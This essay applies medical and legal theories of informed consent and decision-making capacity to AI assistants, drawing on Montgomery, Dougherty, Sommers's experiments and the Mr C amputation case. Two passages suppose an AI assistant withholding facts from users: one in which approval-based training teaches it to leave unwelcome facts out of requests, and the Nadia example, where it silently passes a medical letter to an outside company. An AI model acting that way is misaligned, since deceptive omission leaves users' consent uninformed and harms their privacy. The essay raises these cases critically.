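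The *Montgomery* test seems the best reading of "relevant" for an AI assistant. Its second part demands more of whoever is asking for consent the more they know about the person. An assistant that has handled a man's correspondence for two years should know far more about his life than a surgeon can know about a patient after two meetings.

### Carelessness, ignorance and honest mistakes

A surgeon who forgets to mention a risk of paralysis leaves his patient as uninformed as one who hides it. Under Sweeney's wording, only hiding the risk invalidates the patient's permission. American courts also distinguish the two, but they can still hold the careless surgeon liable. In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), the California Supreme Court reserved battery for doctors who perform a treatment the patient has not agreed to, and treated failure to disclose a risk as negligence. Although Sweeney counts negligent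 violations of body integrity, his definition does not cover the forgetful surgeon, because the patient's permission counts as freely given.

The word may even exclude some deception. *Unintentional deception still deceives* (Hardman, 2023) argues that a definition of deception in clinical practice should not require intention. On that definition, a doctor could deceive a patient without meaning to, and Sweeney's condition would not cover it.

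AI systems make the problem worse. If a company trains an assistant to write requests that users approve, training favours leaving out unwelcome facts, because requests without them get more approvals. No engineer planned this, and it is unclear whether the assistant intends anything. Permission from thousands of people who lack the same fact would then meet Sweeney's condition. A better test would be whether the system, or whoever runs it, knew or should have known the fact and its importance.

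Some facts are missing because nobody knows them. A patient takes a drug, and three years later researchers discover a rare side effect that would have put her off. If that made her consent invalid, doctors could never tell whether they had permission to treat anyone. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, shares Renzo's concern for the person who receives consent, and argues that people must be able to observe whether they have it. Bolinger builds on Miller and Wertheimer's *fair transaction model*, which says that a person may go ahead if he has treated the other person fairly and responds reasonably to what he reasonably believes is her consent. The doctor who prescribed the drug meets that test.

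The model also helps with mistakes that the asker notices but did not cause. If the woman tells her neighbour to enjoy the five-minute ride, he knows she has the wrong shops in mind. He has said nothing false, but he would be treating her unfairly if he took the bicycle without correcting her. Sweeney's wording gives the right result here because the neighbour deliberately withholds a relevant fact.

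### Disclosure without understanding

"Withheld" suggests silence about the truth, which most lies involve. A man who says he is single, for example, withholds the fact that he is married. But a doctor can deceive a patient while withholding almost nothing, by giving her an accurate leaflet and then falsely telling her that its figures are out of date. She then can't use the information in it. A surgeon can also mislead with a true statement, by saying that none of his patients has ever suffered paralysis from an operation he has performed twice.

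In other cases, silence doesn't count as withholding information. *Sexual Consent and Lying About One's Self* distinguishes wearing make-up or hair dye where people expect it from concealing something in order to deceive. Expectations also matter when someone sells a used car. The seller need not volunteer that he would accept a lower price, but he should mention that the brakes are failing.

A person can also disclose a fact in a way that keeps others from noticing or understanding it. In *Montgomery*, the judges said that a doctor doesn't do her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she can't reasonably expect the patient to grasp. A warning on page 31 of a forty-page document that hardly anyone will read isn't much better than no warning. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill explain why in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007). They argue that disclosure is an act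 of communication that succeeds only if it suits the audience, and they object to treating information as something one person simply hands to another. On their view, patients waive particular duties that doctors owe them, and can do so without a complete account of the treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them among those who see consent requirements mainly as protection against wrongs such as assault, deceit and coercion.

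A patient may fail to understand a disclosure even when it is short, clear and honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the typical account, on which sufficiently informed consent requires full disclosure and full understanding of what the doctor has disclosed. Few people would meet that standard, since surveys of people in clinical trials have repeatedly found that many misunderstand important points, such as that chance decides which treatment they get. If valid consent required full understanding, researchers would be wronging a large share of their volunteers, including those to whom they had patiently explained everything.

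Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich avoid this result by separating what a person must understand from what she only needs to be told. She must understand that someone is asking for her permission, what the permission is for, and how to give or refuse it. Ezra didn't understand this, because he thought Daria was asking whether he was warm enough. The person asking must also disclose other relevant facts, such as side effects, because someone who hides them takes improper control of the decision. But the person consenting doesn't have to understand those facts, so a patient who daydreams through a good explanation of the side effects can still give valid consent.

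This view faces a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against accounts based on preventing abuse. A doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent and worked with similar patients. But if the patient only needed a fair chance to understand, she has already had one. Defenders can reply that the doctor has another reason to explain again, such as concern for the patient's welfare. A better reply may be that the chance stops being fair once the doctor can see that the patient has misunderstood and that another minute of explanation might correct this. That would also explain why the neighbour has to mention the right shops. A patient whose mental state prevents her from understanding at all raises a separate question about capacity.

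Sweeney's condition is close to the fair-chance view, but it lacks even the minimal requirement of understanding that Millum and Bromwich keep. By the glossary's literal wording, Ezra's yes was freely given.

### Which lies defeat consent?

Traditionally, the law treats a lie as defeating consent if it is about the act itself (*fraud in the factum*), but not if it is only about the reasons for agreeing to it (*fraud in the inducement*). If a surgeon tells a patient he will remove her appendix and removes her kidney instead, she hasn't consented to what he did. If he removes her appendix but lied about the price, her consent still counts under this rule because she agreed to that operation.

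Whether the law treats a lie as being about the act a person consented to depends on how that act is described. A partner's lie about having HIV is about the act itself if a woman agreed to "sex without a risk of HIV", but not if she agreed to "sex". In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers collects cases that are hard to reconcile. In 1888 a New York court upheld the kidnapping conviction of a man who had lured a woman onto a steamship to Panama by falsely promising her work as a governess, when he meant to put her in a brothel. Two years later another New York court found no kidnapping when a young man boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job at $35 a month that really paid one Mexican dollar. The court called it "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

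Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), rejects any fixed list of facts that matter. His target is what he calls the Lenient Thesis, that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about such things as natural hair colour, occupation or romantic intentions. A *deal-breaker* is a feature of an encounter that would make the person unwilling to go ahead if she knew of it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

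1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone without their valid consent.
2. A person's consent covers only what she means to allow.
3. She does not mean to allow an encounter that has a deal-breaking feature.
4. So someone who deceives her about a deal-breaker has sex with her without valid consent, which is seriously wrong.

The argument draws on the idea that each person decides for herself which features of sex matter. If a woman refuses to sleep with soldiers, a judge has no right to tell her that a man's occupation is unimportant.

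Critics have attacked most of these steps. Bolinger cites a reply by Hallie Liberto, who argues that a person can consent to something without intending every significant aspect of it. Manson (2017), in *How not to think about deceptive sex*, is among those who deny that all deal-breakers have the same effect. He treats impersonating someone's partner as a far stronger deal-breaker than lying about a job. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, defends the lenient view, arguing that deception need not seriously undermine consent and that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, consent may be only part of the reason. A lie about HIV, for example, also exposes someone to an infection.

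Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, accept Dougherty's verdict but not his explanation. Its second and third steps don't mention deception, so they apply equally to honest mistakes. Suppose a man believes that his divorce is final, but a clerk has lost the papers. He sleeps with a woman who would never sleep with a married man. On Dougherty's explanation he lacked her consent, though he may be blameless. Bromwich and Millum instead attribute the problem to the deceiver's interference with a decision that belongs to the other person, and the man in this example did not interfere with the woman's decision.

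Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, refine the old legal line. They think the victim's consent is valid but does not cover the act that took place. Conventions of meaning help to settle what an agreement covers. Someone who agrees to sex with a condom has not agreed to sex after her partner secretly removes it, whereas a white lie does not change the act. Lawyers can then appeal to these conventions as well as to a judge's sense of what is essential. But the result also depends on how other people use words, so someone with unusual concerns could be less protected unless she states them clearly.

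The law remains unsettled. When the British Criminal Law Reform Now Network consulted on sexual consent, deception and mistake, it put forward ten alternative proposals from different experts.

Much of the resistance to Dougherty's account comes from the fear that courts would have to treat a lie about a job as rape. An AI system deciding what to say before it acts can follow a strict standard without sending anyone to prison. If a fact may be a deal-breaker for the user, the system can mention it and ask, which adds a sentence and perhaps leads the user to refuse. The seriousness of the wrong also depends on the right violated. On Dougherty's account, a neighbour who gets the bicycle by lying about a deal-breaker has taken it without permission, but this is a far less serious wrong than rape.

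### What ordinary people say

Sommers tested whether the general public agrees with the philosophers. She gave American adults short stories in which one person agrees to something after another lies about what he knows is a deal-breaker for them. In one, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, Frank falsely tells her he isn't married, and she sleeps with him. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Between 48 and 100 people rated each story in the table.

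| The lie | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police looking for guns say they are looking for drugs | 82 |
| A man says he is unmarried | 77 |
| A seller says a house has no termites | 73 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon says insurance will pay for ankle surgery | 67 |
| A man with HIV denies it and infects his partner | 49 |

In Ellen's case, 32 percent gave the maximum score and only 12 percent gave a score below 50. For the ankle surgery, 66 percent gave a score above 50. People still disapproved of the lies, and rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100. When Sommers repeated five of the stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, most again saw consent in each story, and the ratings did not differ significantly between sex, surgery, searches, research and contracts.

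Sommers tested whether participants would count any yes as consent by giving 111 people one of two stories about Kevin and Ann. In one, Kevin gets Ann to sleep with him by falsely saying he is unmarried, and in the other by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. A separate group had judged the lie and the threat about equally wrong. Ann says yes in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat, so participants did not treat every yes as consent. One wrote of the deceived Ann that she "still had a choice, which she made".

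The result for medicine is less clear. In another experiment, 101 people read about Sophia, who wants a bunion removed only if her insurance will pay. In one version, she learns that it won't and refuses, but the surgeon operates anyway while she is unconscious for something else. In the other, the surgeon lies about the insurance and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie. Participants also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating than the one who ignored her refusal. But 42 is still below the middle of the scale, and 60 percent of those who read about the lie said that as jurors they would find the surgeon liable for battery, compared with 69 percent of those who read about the refusal.

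Some lies did defeat consent. When a man pretended to be his twin brother to sleep with the brother's girlfriend, the average rating was 26. Sommers then tested whether such lies matter because people care so much about what the lie concerns or because it concerns the act itself. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants students to learn, and he cares less about which part of his body the professor examines. Participants saw more consent when the professor lied about the students learning than when he lied about the body part. The same pattern appeared in stories about a tattoo and a purchase, with 604 participants in total. This result resembles the old legal distinction and goes against Dougherty's view, which implies that the lie about what matters most to Brett should undermine his consent most.

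The explanation is still incomplete. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that testing it properly requires a way to measure what is essential to an act without relying on judgements about consent. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021) suggest that ordinary people link valid consent to having the capacities for autonomous choice, whether or not the person uses them. This fits the cases of lying well, because a deceived adult still has these capacities, but it fits the blackmail case less well, because Ann still has them under blackmail.

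An AI system that learned the concept of consent from ordinary judgements would probably learn this pattern. It might refuse to lie, because people also condemn lying, but it would tend to treat the permission as valid if someone else had told the lie or if it had already told the lie itself. That could change the rank of a breach in Sweeney's scheme. Suppose a doctor falsely tells a healthy man that he is dying, and the man asks for help to end his life. The man knows what act he is requesting, so a system that had learned the popular concept might count his request as valid and put the killing at level 0. Sommers did not test anything so extreme, and people might well reject that conclusion.

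User complaints would not reliably correct the mistake. One participant said he had consented of his own free will even though, as he recalled, a doctor had lied to him about insurance. Sommers thinks many deceived people don't assert their rights because they believe they have given them up. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) found that contract terms people had not read when they signed still affected them once they discovered the deception.

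Sommers recommends telling jurors that the legal meaning of consent may differ from the ordinary one, though she doesn't conclude that the public is right. Developers could give the same warning to the people who label their training examples, and ask them separately whether the person in the example said yes, whether that person was lied to, and whether they would have agreed if they had known the truth.

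### The letter from the clinic

Nadia shows her AI assistant a letter from her clinic, written in a language she reads badly. The assistant asks, "Shall I translate this for you?" and she says yes. It sends the letter to an outside translation company, which keeps copies for thirty days. The assistant doesn't mention this. Nadia's former husband works at the company, and she would have refused if she had known where the letter was going.

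| Standard | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Professional | No fault, if such assistants don't ordinarily mention outside companies |
| Reasonable person | The assistant should probably have said that an outsider would keep a medical letter |
| *Montgomery* | It should also have named the company, if Nadia's emails showed where her former husband works |
| Individual | It should have named the company even if it could not have known about him |
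| Old legal line | Her consent stands if the act is "translating the letter" and fails if it is "showing the letter to strangers" |
| Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa | It depends on whether "translate this", said to an assistant, conventionally covers passing the letter on |
| Dougherty | No valid consent if the silence deceived her, because she would have refused |
| Ordinary judgement | Probably consent, though Sommers tested lies and not omissions |
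| Sweeney | Valid, unless the silence was intentional |

Sweeney's ruling depends on why the assistant was silent. If the company that runs it removed the sentence about the copies because fewer people agreed after hearing it, the company had the same reason as the obstetrician, and the permission is invalid. If a programmer deleted the sentence by accident, the permission is valid on Sweeney's wording, although Nadia knows no more than in the first case. If the translation company began keeping copies an hour earlier without telling anyone, the assistant has treated her fairly, but it should still tell her once it finds out, so that she can ask for the copy back.

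The condition would handle all three versions better if it said that a person gives permission freely only if:

- she understands what she is being asked to permit;
- the asker has given her a fair chance to take in any fact that it knows or should know, and that either a reasonable person in her position or she herself would be likely to think important; and
- the asker has not led her to believe anything false about such a fact.

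For an AI system, "the asker" has to include whoever designs and runs it. A lie by someone else needs a further rule, like the one for threats by third parties. If the assistant discovers that a clinic lied to Nadia to get her agreement, it should tell her before acting on that agreement.

The wording is still too loose for people whose concerns nobody could guess. It could also become too strict for an assistant that takes hundreds of small steps a day, because a user told about each one will soon stop listening. And an assistant that searched Nadia's emails for possible objections would invade the privacy it was trying to protect. It would have been simpler to tell her which company would receive the letter and how long the company would keep it, so that she could have spotted the problem herself.

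## The right-mind condition and tests of decision-making capacity

Nadia could have spotted the problem because she could connect a company's name with her former husband. With a high fever, she might have heard the name, said yes and gone back to sleep. Her yes would not have meant much, even though nobody had threatened her or hidden anything from her. To exclude permission of this kind, Sweeney requires the person to be in their "right mind".

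Courts have long used similar words. As *Decisional Capacity Determination in Patients With Cancer* recounts, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1914 that every human being "of adult years and sound mind" has a right to decide what happens to their own body. Neither phrase gives a doctor or an AI system a way to recognise a sound mind.

### Why a state of mind can defeat consent

Consent gives people control over what others do to them. DeGrazia and Millum therefore base the duty to obtain consent from competent patients on respect for their autonomy. But saying yes gives someone control only if her answer depends in some way on what she wants. Suppose the woman with the bicycle has a fever and agrees to whatever anyone asks. She says yes when her neighbour asks whether he may take the bicycle, and yes again when he asks whether she would rather he left it. Because she would say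 yes whatever she wanted, her answers give her no control over the bicycle.

An impairment can undermine consent in several ways. A man whose illness makes him believe that one of his kidneys belongs to his brother may agree to give it "back". A heavily medicated woman may understand each risk of an operation but forget it before she can compare it with the next. During a manic episode, a man may give away money he has spent thirty years saving. He knows what he is doing and can explain it, but the choice has little to do with anything he cared about before.

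The condition also serves to protect patients. Defenders of informed consent often argue, following John Stuart Mill, that patients usually judge their own good better than doctors do and care about it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main arguments for requiring consent. A delirious patient has lost much of that advantage. But protection can't be the whole explanation, because it would also allow doctors to overrule a clear-headed patient whenever they were confident she was making a mistake.

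Having control over a decision doesn't require wisdom or even much thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the medical idea of capacity developed largely independently of philosophical theories of autonomy, which are too abstract to guide an assessment and tend to count too many ordinary decisions as non-autonomous. A man who buys a motorbike on a whim may not meet a philosopher's standard for autonomy, but he still owns the motorbike and owes the debt.

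### Diagnosis, outcome or ability

A *status test* judges whether someone can make decisions by the group they belong to, such as children or patients with a certain diagnosis. It is easy to apply and predictable, and the law still uses age in this way for many purposes. It has worked poorly for diagnoses. Doctors and courts once assumed that people with mental illnesses or cognitive impairments could decide nothing for themselves, and many people lost a great deal of freedom as a result. People with the same diagnosis can differ widely in their ability to decide, and one person's ability can change within a day. A patient whose medicine makes her drowsy may be perfectly able to make decisions in the time between doses, and someone with moderate dementia may follow a conversation at home that would confuse her in an unfamiliar hospital ward.

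Under an *outcome test*, a person lacks capacity if her choice is bad enough. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert defend a version of this test for cases like that of a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy because it terrifies her, even though it helped her once before and nothing else has worked. Her reasoning is hard to fault, since her decision follows from what she currently cares about most. Culver and Gert would still call her incompetent to refuse, because most reasonable people would judge the choice irrational.

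A man who has spent years on dialysis, with no prospect of a transplant, might decide to stop, knowing that he will die. Reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much, and a capacity test based on what most of them think would make his right to decide depend on majority opinion. There is also a historical worry, because doctors used to infer incapacity merely from a patient's refusal of their advice, so patients could decide for themselves only if they agreed with their doctors.

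Medicine and law now mostly use a *functional test* of whether a person can make the particular decision in front of her. The assessor considers how she reaches her choice, not whether it is a good one. She might fail the test for a complicated investment and pass it for a haircut on the same afternoon. Doctors therefore no longer rely only on general memory and orientation tests, such as saying where she is or counting back from 100 in sevens, to judge whether a patient can decide about her treatment.

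Sweeney's definition mixes all three approaches. His examples of schizophrenia, depression and dementia fit a status test. "Rational" could describe either the choice or the way someone makes it. The phrase "isn't thinking very straight" comes closest to a functional test, but it concerns thinking in general, and a person who thinks poorly about one subject may think well about another.

### What a person has to be able to do

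The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum set out the most influential functional test in a 1998 book, based on four abilities.

- *Understanding* is grasping the relevant facts. An assessor explains the treatment and asks the patient to describe it in her own words.
- *Appreciation* is accepting that the facts apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an elderly woman with dementia and gangrenous feet who could repeat that her surgeons wanted to amputate and thought she might die. She also talked about what she would do once her feet had healed.
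- *Reasoning* is being able to compare the options and their likely consequences in the light of what one wants.
- *Expressing a choice* requires some outward sign, which could be a blink. Some patients who have had strokes can think clearly but can't give one.

Appreciation causes the most trouble in practice, because assessors have to distinguish delusions from unusual convictions. A Christian Scientist may reject her doctor's prognosis because she believes that only prayer heals. This does not make her fail the test, because her belief comes from religious doctrine rather than from losing touch with reality. Some theorists would also require patients to imagine what life would feel like after each option. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people are poor at predicting their own feelings, so this requirement would disqualify many healthy adults, and a workable test has to count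 most adults as capable most of the time.

Grisso and Appelbaum also helped to design the MacCAT-T, an interview that scores patients on the four abilities. The scores fall along a range with no pass mark, so the assessor must judge whether the patient's decision about treatment will stand.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test for England and Wales. Everyone is presumed to have capacity until someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. A person is unable to make a decision if she lacks any one of four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to retain it long enough to decide, to use or weigh it, and to communicate her decision by some means. The inability must result from a temporary or permanent impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to do so.

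Under the Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show incapacity. In the Court of Protection case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge said that a capable adult has an absolute right to accept or refuse treatment, whether or not the decision is wise, and need not justify it to anyone.

Researchers often treat the British and American lists as equivalent, taking "use" to cover appreciation (people don't use information they don't believe) and "weigh" to cover reasoning, but there is no real consensus on this. The Act doesn't separately require belief, so an English assessor evaluating the woman with gangrenous feet has to argue that she cannot use or weigh information about a danger she doesn't think exists.

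Both lists may be too loose for anorexia. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with the illness, who scored about as well as healthy people on the MacCAT-T. Most of them meant to go on losing weight, and they said that thinness mattered more to them than family, work or life itself. Tan and colleagues suggest that such values are "pathological" because the illness produces them. That would distinguish these women from a Jehovah's Witness, but doctors diagnose anorexia partly by the overwhelming desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains little. The proposal would also disqualify every patient with the diagnosis, which brings back the status test. Tony Hope and colleagues describe something more like an illusion, in which a woman feels fat while knowing that she is dangerously thin, and acts on the feeling when she has to choose. This seems a better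 reason to doubt her refusal, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that would reliably avoid disqualifying other people for their unusual values.

### Mr C's foot

The modern English test owes much to the case of a man known only as Mr C. According to University Hospital Southampton, he stabbed his wife in 1962 and was sentenced to seven years in prison. Doctors there diagnosed him with schizophrenia and had him moved to Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, where he spent about thirty years. His delusions included a belief that he had had an international career in medicine.

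In September 1993, when Mr C was 68, one of his feet became gangrenous. A surgeon advised amputating the leg below the knee. The Independent reported that doctors put his chance of surviving without the operation at 15 percent. Mr C replied that he would rather die with two feet than live with one. He agreed to more limited treatment, and his condition improved. But the hospital would not promise not to amputate in future, so he went to court.

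Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. According to *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*, a case summary from the barristers' chambers 4PB, he held that nobody had shown that schizophrenia left Mr C unable to understand the nature, purpose and effects of the amputation. The judge barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without Mr C's written consent.

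| What the person must be able to do | Evidence about Mr C |
|---|---|
| Understand and retain the information | The hospital's side did not show that he couldn't |
| Believe it, or appreciate that it applies to him | He expected to survive, but took death seriously enough to say that he preferred it to losing a foot |
| Use or weigh it | He compared the risk of dying with life after an amputation, and accepted treatment that left him his leg |
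| Communicate a choice | He did so repeatedly, and went to court to have it respected |

The second row is the hardest to judge. Mr C imagined himself a distinguished doctor and disagreed with his surgeon's prognosis, so he might well have been deluded about his foot. But he admitted that something was wrong with it and let people treat it, unlike the woman who expected hers to heal by itself. Although his delusion was about medicine, it doesn't seem to have caused his decision. The Conversation reports that Mr C survived, moved to a hostel not long afterwards and kept both legs until he died. His capacity can't be judged by whether he survived.

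Sweeney lists schizophrenia among conditions in which someone "might not be" in their right mind. If "might" means only that a system should look more closely, the list is compatible with Thorpe's decision, but the system would still need something like Thorpe's three stages to assess the person's capacity. If the system treats the diagnosis as proof that someone isn't in their right mind, Mr C can't validly agree to anything. The doctors who saved his leg had his permission for the limited treatment, but that permission would be invalid, and they would have violated his right to body integrity by cleaning his wounds.

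Mr C's refusal raises a different problem, because "right mind" in Sweeney's definition applies only to permission. Read literally, the definition rules out amputation without valid permission, however ill Mr C is. It also rules out amputating the leg of a delirious man who refuses because he thinks the surgeon is a butcher. But Sweeney also lists failing to help a human "right in front of you, to survive" as a level 1 breach when helping takes little self-sacrifice, and he makes no exception for people who validly refuse help. A surgical system would therefore commit a level 1 breach by respecting Mr C's refusal, and probably another by operating, since amputation causes major pain. The entry on failing to help needs an exception for refusals by people with capacity, which would require a test of capacity for refusals as well as for permissions.

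Such cases are still hard to decide with a functional test. About twenty years after Mr C's case, a woman, JB, who also had a psychiatric disorder and a gangrenous foot, refused to have her leg amputated. According to the judgment, reproduced by BioDiritto, some of her doctors thought she lacked capacity and others thought she was simply being unwise. The court found that she could decide. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers conclude that her disorder and flawed reasoning were not enough to show that she lacked capacity. They also warn against asking whether a patient can "fully" understand, because the Act does not require that. In a later case reported by The Independent, another judge found that a man who refused amputation of part of his gangrenous leg did lack capacity, and allowed doctors to sedate or restrain him for the operation. An outcome test would treat him and JB alike because they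 made nearly the same choice, and so would a status test if they had the same diagnosis.

### Riskier choices

Some writers think that people need more capacity when more is at stake. The bioethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale in 1985. For a safe treatment that plainly benefits the patient, he thought she only needed to be aware of her situation and go along with the treatment. If the treatment is more dangerous or its benefits less certain, she must understand the options. If she makes a choice that looks both very dangerous and irrational to others, she must appreciate what it means for her and give reasons based on her own beliefs and values.

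Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar scale in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Its most disputed consequence is that a patient can have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. This can happen when she will die without a safe and effective treatment. She would lose little by mistakenly accepting it but would lose her life by mistakenly refusing it, so refusal requires a higher level of ability. Her ability may meet the threshold for accepting but not the one for refusing.

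Mark Wicclair and other critics find it hard to accept that a patient could be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it, since she has the same abilities and considers the same facts either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, and whose skill doesn't decline when her place at chef school depends on the next one. Culver and Gert add that the point of finding someone competent is to let her decide either way, and that if only her consent can count, the doctor will get the result he recommends whatever she says.

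Buchanan and Brock can agree that a patient's ability is the same whether she accepts or refuses treatment. On their account, any threshold for capacity is a compromise between letting people choose and protecting them from harm. If protection had no value, we would honour every choice anyone could express. Accepting and refusing expose the patient to different amounts of harm, so the best compromise may differ too. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it also makes "she lacks capacity to refuse" partly a judgement about her welfare. The stricter test will mostly apply to patients who disagree with their doctors.

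A more modest version of the scale keeps one threshold for ability and lets the stakes determine how *sure* we must be that the person meets it. Suppose that honouring an incapable person's refusal would be nine times as bad as overruling a capable person's. If *p* is the probability that she is capable, honouring her refusal has the lower expected harm when 9(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 0.9. If the two corresponding mistakes about her acceptance would be equally bad, *p* > 0.5 is enough to honour it. So if we think she is 80 percent likely to be capable, we would still honour her acceptance but question her refusal. This difference comes from our uncertainty about her ability, which another conversation or a night's sleep might remove. Under the original sliding scale, we could know exactly how able she is and still question only her refusal.

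English law is not entirely settled on whether more serious decisions require greater capacity. Lord Donaldson said in *Re T* (1992) that they do, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 has a single standard of proof and no separate threshold for refusals.

The asymmetry may matter less outside hospitals. An AI assistant usually asks to do something that would otherwise not happen, such as selling a camera or moving savings to another account. Refusing leaves the person's situation unchanged, so the scale requires more capacity to agree than to refuse. This fits the ordinary rule that people need no special qualification to refuse. The scale and the rule conflict only when refusing is dangerous, as when a man with chest pains tells his assistant not to call an ambulance.

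### The disability-rights objection

Some critics would abolish capacity tests as a ground for taking decisions away from people. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others". *Legal capacity* is the standing to hold rights and exercise them, for instance by consenting to surgery or signing a lease. *Mental capacity* is skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person. The committee that monitors the convention interprets Article 12 to mean that a deficit in mental capacity, real or supposed, can never justify denying someone legal capacity (General Comment No. 1, 2014).

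General Comment No. 1 of the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the functional test, along with the status and outcome tests, for two reasons. People apply the functional test in a discriminatory way to those with disabilities. The test also relies on the assumption that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind, and anyone who fails it loses a basic right.

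The committee wants *supported decision-making* to replace substitutes who decide for disabled people. A man with a learning disability might have his sister go through a phone contract with him in short sentences, or ask a trusted friend to sit in on the call. Other people need a sign language interpreter, or a record made in advance of what they want during a crisis. The person chooses the support and may refuse it. If significant efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

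The complaint about discrimination has some merit even when applied to the Mental Capacity Act. Two people may be equally unable to weigh a decision, one because of a brain injury and the other because she is infatuated with a salesman, but only the first can lack capacity under the Act. If Parliament dropped the requirement of an impairment, the Act would treat people more equally, but it would also let officials examine the decisions of anyone who seemed foolish.

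The objection that assessors can't read minds seems weaker. An assessor doesn't need direct access to a patient's thoughts to notice that she can't say what operation she is about to have. Assessors do make mistakes, especially about whether a patient believes the information she is given and can weigh it, but so do judges who have to decide whether someone signed out of fear. The usual response to such mistakes is to require better evidence and allow appeals.

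A harder question for the committee is what to do when a person's will and preferences conflict. Suppose a woman with an infection becomes delirious and refuses antibiotics because she thinks the nurses are poisoning her. She has always taken medicine willingly, and she wants to live. Her present preference is to be left alone, but her lasting will is to recover. Anyone who treats her on the "best interpretation" of the two has decided that her spoken refusal doesn't express what she wants. It is hard to see how they could justify that without saying that the delirium has left her unable to use the facts, which amounts to finding that she lacks capacity. Someone who obeyed her refusal would avoid that finding but let her die because of a belief she would be horrified to have acted on.

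Agreement raises a similar difficulty. If a man with advanced dementia signs his house over to a caller, his family needs grounds for getting it back. The committee calls for safeguards against undue influence, but the caller may have only asked for the house, without using any undue influence.

The objection is a strong argument against a list of diagnoses like Sweeney's and a good reason to offer help before judging anyone, but it doesn't show that we can do without a test. The condition could require that the person be able, with whatever help she will accept, to understand what someone is proposing to do, believe that it concerns her, weigh it against what matters to her and make her answer known. Anyone who doubts that she can do this would need evidence about the decision at hand. An AI system is well placed to help because it can explain the same contract repeatedly and in different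 ways without losing patience. But if it is also trying to get her agreement, its explanations could steer her, so the help should come from someone else.

### What ordinary people require

Three experiments by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers are the basis for the claim that ordinary people look for the ability to decide, whether or not the person uses it. The experiments varied the ability and its use separately. In one story, a doctor offers Marvin optional surgery for ankle pain and he says yes. Some participants read that Marvin thinks the choice through carefully, others that he is perfectly able to do so but doesn't bother, and others that he is completely incapable of weighing pros and cons. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent". The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning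 more valid consent.

| Story | Able, and thinks it through | Able, but doesn't | Unable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or a police search (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Surgery, with four kinds of lapse (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Sale of a bracelet (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In the second study, the capable but careless Marvin gave in to an impulse, peer pressure or superstition, or failed to inform himself. In the story, surgery was the wrong choice for him, and he would have refused it if he had thought properly. His consent still scored about as high as a careful Marvin's when surgery was the right choice. This result agrees with the Mental Capacity Act's tolerance of unwise decisions and conflicts with the view of philosophers who hold that consent is valid only if the person actually decides rationally or authentically.

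The scores for the incapable Marvin are well below the others but surprisingly high. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so on average people leaned towards accepting the consent of a man who could not weigh pros and cons at all. In the bracelet story, the cause of the incapacity was more concrete. Jessica is in hospital, and her friend Sam asks whether he can sell a diamond bracelet that she treasures. When powerful medication left her unable to think the decision through, the average fell to 2.75.

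In the bracelet study, people also drew practical conclusions from these judgements. Sam sells the bracelet to Melanie, who knows nothing about how he got permission. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81 percent of participants said that Melanie was the rightful owner. The figure was 57 percent when Jessica could have thought carefully but didn't, and 21 percent when the medication prevented her. Even when Jessica could have thought carefully but didn't, people mostly condemned Sam, because he suspected that Jessica would regret the sale. They could regard her permission as valid and still think it wrong of him to use it.

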